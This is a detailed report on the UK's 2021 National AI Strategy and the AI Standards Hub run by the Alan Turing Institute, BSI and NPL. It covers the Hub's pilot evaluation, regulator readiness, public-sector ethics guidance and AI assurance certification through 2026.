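# The AI Standards Hub and the Alan Turing Institute in the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

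## What the 2021 strategy asked of the Turing, BSI and NPL

The *National AI Strategy* is the UK government's ten-year plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. Two ministries published it on 22 September 2021: the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, then under Kwasi Kwarteng, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then under Nadine Dorries. It followed a 2018 AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion. In January 2021 the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, had called for a full national strategy to build on that deal.

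The strategy has three "pillars". The first covers what AI research and business need to grow, such as skilled people, data, computing power and finance. The second is about spreading the use of AI to every sector and region. The third is governance, which includes regulation, technical standards and safety. Ministers made the Office for AI, a policy team inside government, responsible for delivering the whole strategy and monitoring progress. A policy team does not run laboratories or write technical standards, so the government turned largely to existing bodies for that work, including the Turing, BSI and NPL.

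### The three institutions

The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing"), founded in 2015 and named after the mathematician and codebreaker, is the national institute for data science and AI. Its staff do research, apply it to practical problems and train younger scientists. They had already written guidance on AI ethics for the civil service, so the Turing could offer expertise and many contacts in universities and government. It had no formal seat in the organisations that agree international standards.

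The British Standards Institution (BSI), founded in 1901, is the government's appointed national standards body. According to the UK government's January 2022 press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, BSI represents the UK in the European standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and publishes more than 2,700 standards a year. By 2021 it was already leading international work on AI terminology, data and bias.

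The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. It has a role in AI policy because claims that a system is accurate or robust mean little until people agree how to measure those properties, and a metrology institute's job is to establish that kind of agreement. In *Getting the Measure of AI*, Stacie Hoffmann, who heads NPL's data science and AI department, argues that confidence in AI has to rest on sound metrics.

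### Standards where there was no AI law

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out good practice for a product, process or service. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which experts were drafting in 2021, describes how an organisation should manage its own development or use of AI. Standards development organisations such as ISO, IEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) produce standards by consensus. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies such as BSI. They send experts to a committee to draft a text, then comment and vote on it before publication. Industry supplies much of the expertise, and a country that sends few people has little say in the wording.

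Laws bind everyone they cover, and regulators and courts enforce them, whereas standards are generally voluntary. A standard can gain some legal weight if a law or regulator refers to it, for instance by accepting compliance with it as one way of meeting a legal duty. A customer can also require compliance in a contract.

Voluntary documents mattered to the government because it had no general AI law and had not decided whether it wanted one. In 2018 ministers had agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. The Information Commissioner's Office would deal with AI that used personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in finance, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical products. The 2021 strategy defended this sector-led approach by arguing that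 AI is hard to separate from the rest of a system, that its uses differ too much for one set of detailed rules, and that a regulator can respond to a particular harm faster than government can design a regime for everything.

The same document acknowledged the drawbacks. Regulators might contradict one another, their remits might overlap, and some problems might fall outside every remit. Fairness was one of its examples. If a bank's lending model turns down one ethnic group more often than another, the Equality Act is relevant. Data protection law also applies because the model runs on personal data, as does the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance on treating customers fairly. These rules don't all define fairness the same way.

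A standard for measuring bias would help here, because all the regulators could point firms to the same method without new legislation. Regulators or legislators would still have to decide how much bias is too much, and the standard could not compel a firm that preferred another method. Standards could therefore make a sector-led system more consistent, but they could not fully replace legislation. The strategy presented them as complementing traditional regulation. *The UK's National AI Strategy*, a later page on the AI Standards Hub's website, also describes non-regulatory tools as possible alternatives to it.

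The government also had an international motive. The UK had left the European Union, and the government worried that growing activity in global standards organisations could overtake any national effort at consistency. The AI Standards Hub puts the concern more bluntly, saying that if the UK did not take part, others might write standards that conflicted with British values.

In July 2022 the government proposed principles for regulators to apply across all sectors, at first without statutory force. The UK still had no AI law on 20 May 2026, when an MP asked ministers where their AI bill was (Hansard, the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence*).

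Standards also underpin AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Somebody audits, tests or certifies the system and reports the result to people who must decide whether to rely on it. The practice comes from accountancy, and an AI auditor, like an accountant, needs criteria to audit against. An agreed standard provides them, so the finding can be as simple as "met" or "not met".

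### The commitments and their deadlines

Five commitments in the strategy concern the three institutions. The table gives the government's wording, with the deadlines from the PDF that ministers presented to Parliament.

| Commitment | Deadline in the strategy | Institution named |
|---|---|---|
| "Pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate UK engagement in AI standardisation globally" | "next 6 months" | None |
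| "Explore with stakeholders the development of an AI technical standards engagement toolkit" | "next 12 months and beyond" | None |
| "Work with The Alan Turing Institute to update guidance on AI ethics and safety" for public servants | "next 12 months and beyond" | The Turing |
| "working with The Alan Turing Institute and regulators to examine regulators' existing AI capacities" | None; work already under way | The Turing |
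| Regional AI research groupings "networked into a national AI effort with the Alan Turing Institute as its hub" | None for the Turing's role; "next 12 months and beyond" for launching the research programme | The Turing |

The first deadline differs between versions of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The web version labels the same group of actions "next 6-12 months". Counting from publication, the pilot was due by September 2022 in that version and by March 2022 in the other. The government named a lead institution in January 2022, before both deadlines. It launched the AI Standards Hub ("the Hub") in October 2022, after both, according to the UK government's *AI Standards Hub* evaluation report. Whether the pilot was late depends on whether it began with the announcement or the opening.

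The strategy's section on standards named BSI and NPL but not the Turing. The government had already set up a "strategic coordination initiative" with BSI and NPL to increase British involvement in global standards organisations. Somebody reading only that section in 2021 might reasonably have expected BSI to run the Hub. On 12 January 2022 the government announced that the Turing would lead the pilot, supported by BSI and NPL and backed by DCMS and the Office for AI. The government did not explain in the announcement how ministers had made the choice. The Turing's prominence in the Hub's later history therefore comes from this decision rather than from the strategy.

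The strategy's promises varied in firmness. "Pilot" commits the government to starting something, though not to keeping it going. "Explore" commits it to very little, since a few meetings with stakeholders would be enough even if no toolkit ever appeared. The AI Standards Hub did later report that it was delivering the toolkit itself. The commitment to the Hub was also less firm than the table suggests. The list of actions says the government would "pilot" it, and the UK government's press release for the launch, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, also treated the trial as settled. But the section on standards lists both the pilot and the toolkit under a sentence that says the government was only "exploring with stakeholders".

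The commitment on guidance was firmer. The Turing had produced the original in 2019 with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, an update was in progress, and the government had specified that it would include interactive workbooks to help civil servants put the guidance into practice. The regulator study also had a definite subject. It was to examine how regulators could monitor and assess products that use AI, handle systems that cross sectors, and use AI in their own work. But the deadline for the guidance was "next 12 months and beyond", which left the completion date open.

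The fifth commitment was the largest and the hardest to check. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme and replace what the government called a "siloed" research landscape with a connected one. The Turing would convene and coordinate it, and give businesses and departments access to the country's AI expertise. The government wrote that this "will" happen, but did not say what powers or money the Turing would have to coordinate universities it did not control, or how anyone could tell whether the coordination had worked.

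The strategy set no budget or numerical target for any of the five. The government could deliver all five in full without gaining influence over international standards or making public services safer.

### The delivery plan and the indicators

Ministers intended to fill some of these gaps later. They promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage of the strategy before the end of 2021, although the timing given in the closing chapter is only "in the near future". They also promised to publish quantitative indicators separately and at regular intervals, so that the government could hold itself to account. Tom Rodden wrote in slides for a talk on the strategy that the plan would follow the Spending Review and include the level of investment in AI.

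The UK government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022) came out late, on 18 July 2022, ten months after the strategy. It is closer to a progress report than a plan, because most of it lists what departments had done or announced, with a short paragraph on the year ahead for some areas. It covers two of the five commitments in the table. It records the Hub pilot, and it reports that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that is the Turing's main funder, was increasing its investment so that the Turing could coordinate AI research, but it gives no figure for the increase. It omits the guidance, the toolkit and the regulator study, although a UK government press release (2022) from the same day noted that the Turing was publishing a report on coordination between regulators.

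In *UK’s National AI Strategy and governance*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, Tom Whittaker found that a lot had happened and that much of it was tangible, "even if in pilot form", but that it was "not straightforward" to connect the outcomes in the Action Plan with the actions in the strategy.

The government said it would update the Action Plan every year, but its page for the plan shows only the July 2022 edition. Officials last changed the strategy's page in December 2022, when they added an infographic of that year's achievements. The government therefore appears not to have published another edition of the plan.

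The Action Plan postponed the indicators. Ministers were still "committed to developing appropriate metrics", and were collecting baseline data on the size of the AI industry. That data became an annual series, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, which now covers employment, revenue, economic output and investment from 2022 to 2025. The series is the closest match to the promised indicators. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2022* refers explicitly to the strategy and describes a method that researchers can repeat each year. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* updated the baseline to help officials monitor their main AI policies.

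The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) reported that the UK had more than 5,800 AI companies, 85% more than two years before, with revenue of £23.9 billion. These figures cannot show whether British experts gained influence at ISO, whether civil servants used the Turing's workbooks, or whether research became better coordinated. They also cannot separate the strategy's effect from that of the worldwide boom in generative AI, which began in late 2022 and would have raised the figures anyway.

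*National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, records that the strategy has been evaluated but the results are not public, and that no budget information is available. The UK is not unusual in this. According to *Indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), most countries' AI strategies are aspirational and do not set out how to implement them or track progress, though Germany and France added some of this detail in later updates.

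Responsibility for the strategy has also moved. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over DCMS's work on AI in 2023. The strategy had named the Office for AI as responsible for implementation, but by 2025 the OECD listed DSIT's AI Policy Directorate instead. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and returned the "digital" brief to DCMS (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The Royal Society's *Changes to government science department* gives the merged ministry's name as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department now runs the sector study.

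Ministers have since adopted a newer plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and track its progress on a public online dashboard. The 2021 strategy never had such tracking, and the dashboard does not cover its commitments. When the MP asked about the missing AI bill in May 2026, the minister pointed to the dashboard and said the government had delivered 75% of the newer plan, according to Hansard.

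## The AI Standards Hub from pilot to 2026

The Hub has a fuller public record than the strategy's other commitments to the Turing, BSI and NPL, because the ministry that funded it also commissioned an evaluation of its first six months. There is plenty of evidence about who ran the Hub and what they produced, but much less about whether their work changed the text of any international standard.

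### From announcement to launch

Chris Philp, then the technology minister, announced the pilot on 12 January 2022, before the Hub had anything for people to use. The UK government said the Turing would first lead roundtables to shape the Hub's activities. The three partners held six, each with a different group: established companies that develop AI, large companies that buy it, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with standards development organisations. They also surveyed more than 300 people. According to a blog post by the AI Standards Hub, every group rated standards as important but had not yet given them as much thought as that rating would suggest, and most people had very little experience of standards work.

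People who agree to answer questions about AI standards probably care about them more than most, so the survey is weak evidence of demand across the economy. It does help explain why the partners designed the Hub to teach beginners and gather scattered information in one place.

The Hub launched on 12 October 2022. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) reports that 108 people attended the launch in person and 916 online. The website opened with a searchable database of nearly 300 standards, and the pilot ran until March 2023.

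Taylor and colleagues treat October 2022, not January, as the start of the pilot. On that basis, the government missed both versions of its deadline, the stricter one by more than six months and the looser one by about three weeks.

### Who ran the Hub and what it offered

The Turing led the pilot, linked the ministry with the other partners, and contributed its research on AI and society. BSI brought its knowledge of how standards committees work, and NPL brought its expertise in measurement. Florian Ostmann, the Turing's head of AI governance and regulatory innovation, spoke for the Hub in RTInsights' *Alan Turing Institute Launches UK AI Standards Hub*.

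DCMS, and from 2023 DSIT, set the Hub's strategic direction, promoted it to other departments and foreign governments, and gave about £1.3 million. The partners also contributed in kind, but the evaluators did not put a figure on those contributions. The Hub was only partly independent of government, given how much of its direction and money came from a ministry, although DSIT officials listed independence among its strengths.

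The work had four parts, which the partners called pillars. The observatory was a set of databases covering standards and government policies. Community work consisted of events, online forums and a newsletter, and training of live sessions and seven online modules. During the pilot, the research pillar produced two reports on strategic questions about AI.

The strategy's "technical standards engagement toolkit" seems to be another name for these services rather than a separate product, because the AI Standards Hub directs readers who want its resources to the training pages. That is more than ministers had promised, but it also means nobody can judge the toolkit separately from the Hub.

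Suppose a firm of ten people sells software that sorts job applications, and a customer asks how it checks for bias. An employee could filter the AI Standards Hub's database and see whether a relevant standard was published or still a draft. The Hub's home page also linked to standards open for public consultation. With a free account, the employee could follow the draft, be notified when its status changed, and take a module on how standards bodies work.

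The employee would click through to the draft on BSI's website, read it and send BSI a comment, perhaps that the proposed bias test needed more data than a small firm has. BSI's AI committee, ART 1, would weigh the comment when it decided what the UK should say to ISO and IEC. Experts from other countries would have to accept the point before the wording changed. The Hub could link the firm to the draft, but it had no control over what the committees did with the comment.

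### What the pilot produced

By the end of the pilot the database listed 346 standards, and users had run more than 6,000 searches. The website had attracted about 15,100 visitors, and people had created 869 accounts. The Turing reported 13 events with 801 live attendees, a total that must leave out the launch. The Hub alerted users to ten changes in the status of standards and recommended that they comment on four drafts.

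Users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. This is the pilot's closest website measure of participation in standards work, since most of the others measure publicity or reading. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many clicks led to a comment, or whether any comment changed a draft.

The regulators' forum is a more promising result. In two early roundtables and in surveys, regulators said they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough, so the partners set up the AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators. It met three times during the pilot and grew from 21 people to 71, from 25 regulatory bodies. Regulators were a useful audience because they can give a voluntary standard some force by referring to it. It is not clear from the attendance figures whether any of the 25 bodies later did so.

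### The 2023 evaluation

DSIT commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, which delivered it in July 2023. The consultants concluded that the partners had run an "extremely successful pilot".

The consultants called their review independent, but most of their evidence came from people with a stake in the result. DSIT ran the survey of users and conducted the 16 interviews, so no outsider asked users what they thought. The only data the consultants gathered themselves came from a questionnaire that DSIT and the three partners filled in. The partners also supplied the monitoring reports. None of this makes the findings false, and the consultants were open about where each finding came from.

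The survey is the weakest part. Between 15 February and 15 March 2023, 29 people answered it, equivalent to 3.34% of the 869 accounts. Taylor and colleagues urge caution with the percentages, because a few answers can move them a long way and because people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Some respondents also skipped questions. The results look more modest as numbers of people:

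| What the survey asked about the Hub | Reported positive share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its resources met expectations | 61% of 28 | 17 |
| Whether it helps the UK AI community influence standards | 68% of 25 | 17 |
| Whether it helps give that community an international voice in standards | 67% of 24 | 16 |
| The same statement, reported a second time | 56% of 25 | 14 |
| Whether it is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge | 82.4%, no base given | Probably 14 of 17 (inferred) |

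The 82.4% figure probably represents 14 out of 17 answers, the only combination with 29 or fewer answers that produces it. That would mean 12 of the 29 respondents did not answer the question, although the executive summary presents the figure as a share of "survey Respondents".

The two results for the statement on an international voice are probably an editing mistake. The questionnaire had three similar statements, about a voice in standards, in market behaviour and in policy decisions, and the consultants may have printed the first one above the results for another. The executive summary gives only the higher figure. When the government publicised the evaluation, it said the Hub had helped give the UK "an internationally recognized voice" in AI standards, according to MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*. The survey evidence for that statement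 is the opinions of 16 people.

The scoring was also generous. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 10, and the consultants counted scores of 6 or more as positive and called the people who gave them "promoters". In the customer surveys that made the term popular, a promoter gives 9 or 10, and someone who gives a 6 is a detractor. The 68% figure came from 25 people, and even if they had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%.

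The interviews are more informative, because people explained what they found useful. Interviewees called the world of standards "impenetrable" and valued having a place that made sense of it. One thought that training let people do more than "just turning up and casting a vote". But most acknowledged that they could not judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards. The partners were confident about the Hub's international influence, while users saw less sign of it.

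Taylor and colleagues did not expect the Hub to achieve its long-term aims in six months, and they described the results as strong first steps. Their findings on how the partners worked together rest mostly on the partners' own accounts. The partners wanted better measures of impact, such as the percentage increase in UK participation in standards work. The evaluation had no such measure, which would have helped to distinguish the Hub's influence from its activity.

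The consultants made five recommendations and treated funding as the immediate priority. They wanted the partners and DSIT to spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years, with less reliance on government funds. The partners hoped DSIT would keep contributing, but DSIT wanted them to own the Hub fully and find other income. The uncertainty had already made it hard for the partners to set long-term goals.

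The other recommendations were to widen the community, choose among users' many requests, set targets and monitor them more simply, and clarify the Hub's international role. The consultants wanted a wider community because interest was strongest around London and few civil society groups had taken part. For the international role, they suggested that DSIT could connect the Hub with the work of British delegations in standards organisations.

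### Funding and summits after the pilot

The Hub continued after its pilot, evidently still with government support. The trade association techUK later described it as "Funded by the UK Government", and the Hub itself credited DSIT with supporting it. Neither gave an amount, so it is unclear what the Hub has cost since March 2023, or whether the partners found the other sources of income the consultants recommended.

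The Hub's international work grew. During the pilot, the partners had made contact with standards and measurement bodies in Germany, the United States and Canada, and had suggested an international network of similar initiatives with the Hub as its secretariat. In February 2025 the Hub co-organised events in Paris alongside the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. The OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* lists the OECD, the UN Human Rights B-Tech Project and SaferAI as the Hub's co-hosts.

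The AI Standards Hub held its first Global Summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025. Ostmann, by then the Turing's Director of AI Governance, spoke at the opening session, according to a Philippine official who attended (Batapa-Sigue, 2025, *Driving global AI cooperation*). Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, gave a keynote on how international standards could help different countries' AI rules work together (OECD, 2025, *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*).

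The AI Standards Hub held its second summit in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, and it addressed more practical questions of standards, measurement and assurance than the first. Partnership on AI, the American non-profit that published *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, ran the summit with the three Hub partners. According to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, speakers noted that companies may be concentrating on technical standards while laws such as the EU AI Act are still developing.

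The summits were useful to British diplomats. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the DSIT official Paul Gaskell cites the Hub and the London summit as proof of Britain's commitment to working with ISO, IEC and the ITU. The summits show that the Hub could bring together people from many countries and earn goodwill, but, like the pilot's figures, they don't show that it changed any standard.

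### Whether the Hub shapes standards

An obvious criticism is that the Hub informs people about standards without shaping them. The trade publication Computer Weekly titled its launch story *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*, and "information" fairly describes most of what the Hub provided. Its partners had promised more. In the same article, Sundeep Bhandari of NPL said the Hub would enable innovators to "access, collaborate and create global standards".

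Some of the best evidence for the criticism comes from the Hub's own supporters. In the 2023 evaluation, the partners suggested that the Hub could develop its own presence in international standards organisations, which implies that it did not have one. They also reported difficulty turning discussions into collaborations.

*Shaping tomorrow*, the UK government's Digital Standards Strategy for 2026 to 2030, gives the Hub a similarly limited role. It covers six priority areas, including AI, and mentions the Hub once, beside the Quantum Standards Network, as an example of an initiative that can help people overcome barriers to taking part in standards organisations. Its example of British influence over an AI standard is ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The strategy notes that this standard draws on a British code of practice, and credits DSIT and the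 National Cyber Security Centre, but not the Hub, with significant input.

The Hub's lack of a separate seat at ISO and IEC can reasonably be defended. The AI Standards Hub's *Events* page lists a consultation session on the draft of that same ETSI standard. During the pilot, the partners held a workshop to inform ISO and IEC's work on transparent and explainable AI, and BSI used Hub activities to bring in new people to comment to its ART 1 committee. A country gains influence over standards partly by having more people who understand a draft and can suggest better wording. BSI was already at ISO and IEC, so a separate seat for the Hub might have added little.

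The defence shows that the Hub gave people a route to influence. It would be much stronger with one example of a Hub user whose comment made it into a published standard. Committees generally keep records of comments and how they dealt with them, so BSI might be able to find one. Until somebody does, it is fair to conclude that the Hub made it easier for more people to take part, but that its effect on the text of standards is unproven. In its Digital Standards Strategy, the government promises to monitor British participation and report publicly every year. Those reports may provide better evidence, though the government doesn't promise to report on the Hub separately.

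### New leadership in 2026

The Turing's turn towards defence and security changed its role in the AI Standards Hub. In an undated notice on its website, the Hub says that NPL and BSI will now lead it because the Turing is moving to "a new mission focussed on AI for national resilience". The notice refers back to March 2026, when the Turing was still helping to run the Glasgow summit, so the Turing had led the Hub for about four years. The Hub describes the Turing as "stepping back from its leadership role" but doesn't specify whether it will keep a smaller role or name the people who will run the Hub.

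A fourth organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), joined the partnership in March 2026. UKAS checks the competence of organisations that test and certify products, so it can help when companies want proof that they meet a standard.

The change could bring the Hub closer to the committees that decide the wording of standards, since BSI runs the British ones. But the Turing brought university contacts and research on AI and society. Unlike the Turing, BSI sells standards, as well as certification, so it may find it harder to preserve the reputation for commercial neutrality that the partners valued during the pilot.

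The Hub's place in government is also unsettled. DSIT sponsored NPL and supported the Hub, while the business department managed the government's relationship with BSI. The July 2026 merger joined the two departments, but in August the senior MP Chi Onwurah complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

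In late November 2026 the Hub's website still displayed the message that it "will reopen soon". In the meantime, a small firm that wants to comment on a draft AI standard has to find the draft through BSI.

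## How the work touched AI safety and assurance

In the strategy, ministers divided AI safety into two problems and assigned them to different groups. The first was that AI already in use could be inaccurate, biased or easy to attack. Ministers expected standards, assurance and better guidance to make these systems trustworthy, and they wanted the Turing, BSI and NPL to do this work. The second was the risk from AI that nobody had built yet. The government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual work and whose goals might conflict with theirs.

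The second problem went to the Office for AI, which was to coordinate how departments assessed long-term risk and check whether government had enough technical expertise. Ministers also promised to start looking ahead for safety problems within six months, and later to work with national security bodies, the armed forces and "leading researchers" on preventing catastrophes. They gave neither the Turing nor the Hub a named role in this work, though Turing staff might have been among those researchers, and ministers expected the national research programme to help safety through its work on AI theory. It would still be unfair to fault either body for failing to reduce a risk that ministers had assigned to others.

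The government's "first focus" was on existing systems, in keeping with earlier British debate. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the UK's approach to AI regulation, progress at companies such as DeepMind raised concerns about catastrophic risk from around 2012, but discussion of regulation at the time was about bias and discrimination.

### Were the regulators ready?

A sector-led system works only if the regulators in each sector understand AI. The Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to find out whether they did, and the Institute published its findings as *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* in July 2022.

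Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors, with advice from a working group convened by the Information Commissioner's Office. They also designed a survey to track how ready every regulator was, but found there was no single list of British regulators to send it to. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they had to compile their own, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses. They piloted the survey but drew their conclusions largely from interviews, so the study describes how regulators saw themselves rather than scoring each one.

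Most regulators did not see themselves as ready for AI. Aitken and colleagues found gaps both in regulating other people's AI and in using AI for regulators' own work, such as spotting breaches of consumer law online. Interviewees blamed a lack of skills and money, poor coordination, and senior leaders who did not know enough about the technology. Regulators also lacked a common vocabulary, and one interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways".

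The regulators did not want a single AI regulator for the whole economy, and they were wary of a coordinating unit inside government because it might threaten their independence. Aitken and colleagues proposed an "AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub", separate from the AI Standards Hub. Its experts would train regulators' staff, look for risks that fell between regulators' remits, and build shared tools. Regulators would join voluntarily, and government would help fund it.

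The researchers recommended that the host be politically independent, respected and expert in AI. The Turing, their own employer, roughly fits that description, so it could plausibly run the body they were recommending. But the preference for a neutral research organisation came from the interviews, where regulators said academic institutions gave them a safe place to talk openly.

In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government agreed that many regulators had gaps in expertise, but only asked the public whether a pooled team of experts would be the best way to fill them. It suggested more support for existing cooperation between regulators as an alternative. In 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators build expertise and tools.

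Thomas and Krook's *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean* credited the Turing's study with informing the white paper and warned that regulators would need more money. techUK agreed that the £10 million would help with individual projects but would not raise regulators' overall funding. It pointed out that the medicines regulator had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have 7.5 a year later. The government does not appear to have created the common capacity hub. The study therefore visibly influenced what ministers wrote, but had much less effect, if any, on how many AI experts regulators employed.

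### Guidance for officials

The Turing's other commitment was to update *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, its 2019 guide for the public sector. The update became a series of eight workbooks. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* reported the release of the first four, with the rest to follow. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) acknowledge several research council grants in the introductory workbook, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*. The institute presented the whole series in a short brief, also titled *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). The institute had done what the strategy asked, although the open-ended deadline makes it impossible to say whether it was on time.

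The workbooks are built around a "Process-Based Governance Framework", which is meant to turn broad principles such as fairness into specific jobs at each stage of a project, from the first design to maintenance after launch. For each job, the team decides who will do it and when to check it again, and keeps a record that lets an outsider see what the team decided and why.

Suppose a council wants software that ranks requests for housing repairs. Before building or buying it, officials following the workbooks would work out whom it might harm and talk to some of those people. They might notice that the old records contain few requests from tenants who speak little English, so software trained on them could put those tenants at the back of the queue. The team would decide what a fair ranking means, write down the reasons, name someone to watch the results, and set a review date. A careless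 team could fill in every page and still buy bad software. The workbooks are guidance, so they depend on a manager who is willing to delay or cancel a project.

There is some evidence that people have used the framework. The best is the Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024), a version for staff at the Department for Business and Trade. The UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* has a chapter that summarises the Turing's guidance and refers readers to the full text. The Data and AI Ethics Community also advertised a one-hour workshop by the Turing on the workbooks.

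David Leslie, the Turing's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, said the 2019 guidance was widely used, but he helped to write it, and UKAuthority's report gives no figures. None of this evidence shows officials changing or dropping an AI system because of the workbooks. The Turing is no longer the only outside source of advice. The Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) describes a panel of outside experts, chaired by Jeni Tennison, that first met in March 2026 and is meant to help shape standards for government.

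### How a standard becomes a certificate

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that ministers had named in the strategy. To meet it, managers must write an AI policy, assign responsibility for carrying it out, and assess the risks of their systems, including the effects on individuals and society. They then choose controls to deal with those risks and justify leaving out any control the standard lists. They also audit themselves, review the results and correct any problems.

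An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. If it wants to convince outsiders that it follows the standard, it can pay a certification body to audit it. The auditors read documents, interview staff and check whether people do what the policy says. ISO does not issue certificates itself, and anyone could set up as a certifier, so UKAS checks the certifiers. UKAS developed its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In January 2026 it granted BSI accreditation for AI certification, according to the measurement and testing association BMTA.

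A customer who sees such a certificate can reasonably conclude that the company has a working system for managing AI, but not that a particular model is safe. For example, a company's recruitment software might mark down older applicants. If the managers had found the problem, recorded it, judged it tolerable and scheduled a review, an auditor could find that they had followed their procedures, because the standard sets no maximum for bias and no minimum for accuracy. The auditor does not have to test the model, and the company may have replaced it by the following month.

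The government seems to have understood this. In its 2023 white paper, it suggested that regulators encourage standards in three layers: management standards as a common base, then standards on specific problems such as bias, then standards for particular sectors. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the first layer.

### From the 2021 roadmap to a new profession

Ministers had assigned the wider development of assurance to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert body inside government. In the strategy, they promised it would publish a roadmap within three months, which it did in December 2021. Its purpose was to identify what a mature assurance industry would need and who should do each part. In the later white paper, ministers promised a portfolio of examples from companies already using assurance techniques.

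Nearly four years after the first roadmap, the government was still trying to make the AI assurance industry reliable. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market and valued their output at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It said this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent assurers were only a small part of this market, so the total is a poor guide to how much outside checking takes place.

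The forecast is even less reliable. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* includes government figures that imply the market will grow more than eighteen-fold in eleven years, but it also quotes a techUK director who expects six-fold growth in a decade.

Buyers of assurance need to know whether the assurer is competent. To help them, the department considered certifying individual assurers, certifying the process they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals, and the law firm Burges Salmon describes the other two as longer-term goals. According to Tech Monitor, officials thought certifying processes would be too complex, slow and expensive for now. They also thought it too early to accredit assurance firms in general, even though UKAS could accredit BSI for the narrower job of certifying management systems.

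The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that turning an occupation into a profession usually involves training or certification, and can include codes of conduct and membership bodies. AI assurance had little of this. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) notes that the field is short of people with the right mix of skills, and has no agreed description of those skills and no professional body to uphold standards.

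In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to start filling these gaps. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. In its initial one-year term, the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering people who follow the code, and a skills framework. It will also set out what information an assurer needs from a client, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. An assurer who cannot see the data or the test results can do little more than repeat the client's claims.

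The consortium's founding members include BSI, NPL and UKAS, but not the Turing. The consortium also has observers, whom BCS does not name. If the consortium succeeds, companies will find it easier to tell qualified assurers from unqualified ones. However, the code is voluntary, and most companies are not legally required to hire an assurer.

### NPL's Centre for AI Measurement

Even a qualified assurer needs good tests. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a test may show how a system performed on one set of data, but a buyer needs to know how far the result applies elsewhere. A hospital might use software that another hospital tested, but with different scanners, different patients and less supervision by doctors.

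The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL) new Centre for AI Measurement is meant to work on this problem. In *NPL to establish new Centre for AI Measurement* (29 January 2026), the laboratory said it would help companies and researchers develop and pilot technical tools for assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the price as £10.5 million before VAT for four years from April 2026. That is most of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund announced with the 2025 roadmap. The department gave NPL the contract without a competition, on the grounds that no reasonable alternative existed.

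The contract includes research on measuring AI "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", so it is closer to frontier models than most of the Hub's work was. Its performance targets, which include three research outputs and three events a year, are easy to meet, and NPL could meet all of them even if no company adopted a better test.

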